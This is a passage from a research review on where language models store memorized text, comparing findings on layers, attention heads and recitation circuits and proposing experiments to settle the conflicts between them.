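| Dentan and colleagues | Distinctive attention in recalled passages | Last layer of 36 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Edits that suppress a passage | Final eight layers |

Most of these results could describe the same process. Suppose a model has learned the line from *Hamlet*. Training has adjusted its lower layers to recognize unusual combinations such as "slings" with "arrows". When the model processes the prompt, these layers store information about the line at several positions, each of which can trigger part of what follows. At "of", attention in the upper layers combines this information with the nearest words, and the last blocks raise the probability of "outrageous".

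In this account, gradients would be large in the lower layers because the model has to recognize the line before it can continue it. Disabling late attention would keep the information from reaching the last position, and editing a late feed-forward unit would suppress the word just before the output. Replacing the state at "slings" might remove "outrageous" but affect "fortune" much less, because the model could predict "fortune" from "outrageous" itself. A readout at "of" might show "outrageous" only in the upper layers, even though the process began in much lower layers and at other positions.

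If so, no single layer formed the word. The lower layers would recognize the passage, and the upper ones would turn that recognition into a particular token. But none of these studies followed the same passage through all the steps, so this account is a plausible combination of separate results rather than something anyone has observed.

### Where the findings conflict

Code cannot fully explain the evidence for the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and passages with repeated sequences and still found that training stored memorized text mainly in those layers. In the smaller models, disabling an attention head in a lower layer also stopped recitation of passages that Dentan and colleagues would mostly class as recalled. The lower layers seem to matter for recalled text as well, even if their attention patterns do not distinguish it.

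The two groups also disagree about passages that a model memorizes after seeing them only a few times. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for these passages and suggest that such memorization may be an illusion, since many of the passages have near-copies in the training data or follow a template. Eichin and colleagues did find a difference between these passages and frequently repeated ones. During training, updates from other text kept weakening the model's memory of the frequently repeated passages, so it needed the repetition to retain them, but the updates had little effect on its memory of the rarer ones.

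Both findings could be true, because one concerns attention in the finished model and the other how training preserves a memory. But if the supposedly rare passages had many near-copies, the counts would understate how often the model saw them. Including near-copies in the counts would help show whether the passages were really rare.

Findings also conflict on how easily recitation breaks. Stoehr and colleagues found memorized continuations harder to corrupt than others, even when they targeted the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Lasy and colleagues found recitation easy to stop and much harder to induce. On web text, their 14-connection circuit could reduce accuracy on memorized tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, but could raise it only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

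Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts the recitation, while the model stores the passage more diffusely. Disrupting the trigger would then stop the output but leave most of the stored text intact. This idea fits Eichin and colleagues' experiment, which disabled a single attention head. It also fits the comparison of twenty models, where disabling one first-layer head in the smallest OLMo 1 changed about 15% of tokens, which would make nearly every passage fail an exact-match test.

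Researchers could easily test this idea by disabling the head, supplying the first few memorized tokens, and checking whether the model continues the passage. If it does, the head is needed mainly to start the passage. If the model still fails at every later token, it needs the head throughout, and there is less reason to treat the trigger as separate from the stored text.

It is also unclear how much attention in the late layers matters. Results from the OCA lens suggested that the last position in the largest GPT-2 needs hardly any information from other positions after layer 35 of 48. But Menta and colleagues greatly reduced recitation by disabling attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo's layers. Memorized text may be an exception to the average measured with the OCA lens, or the two models may differ.

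Dentan and colleagues propose disabling attention separately for guessed and recalled passages. On their account, guessed passages should depend more on the lower blocks and recalled ones on the upper blocks. Running the OCA lens on the same passages would show whether the last position still needs information from the rest of the text in the upper blocks.
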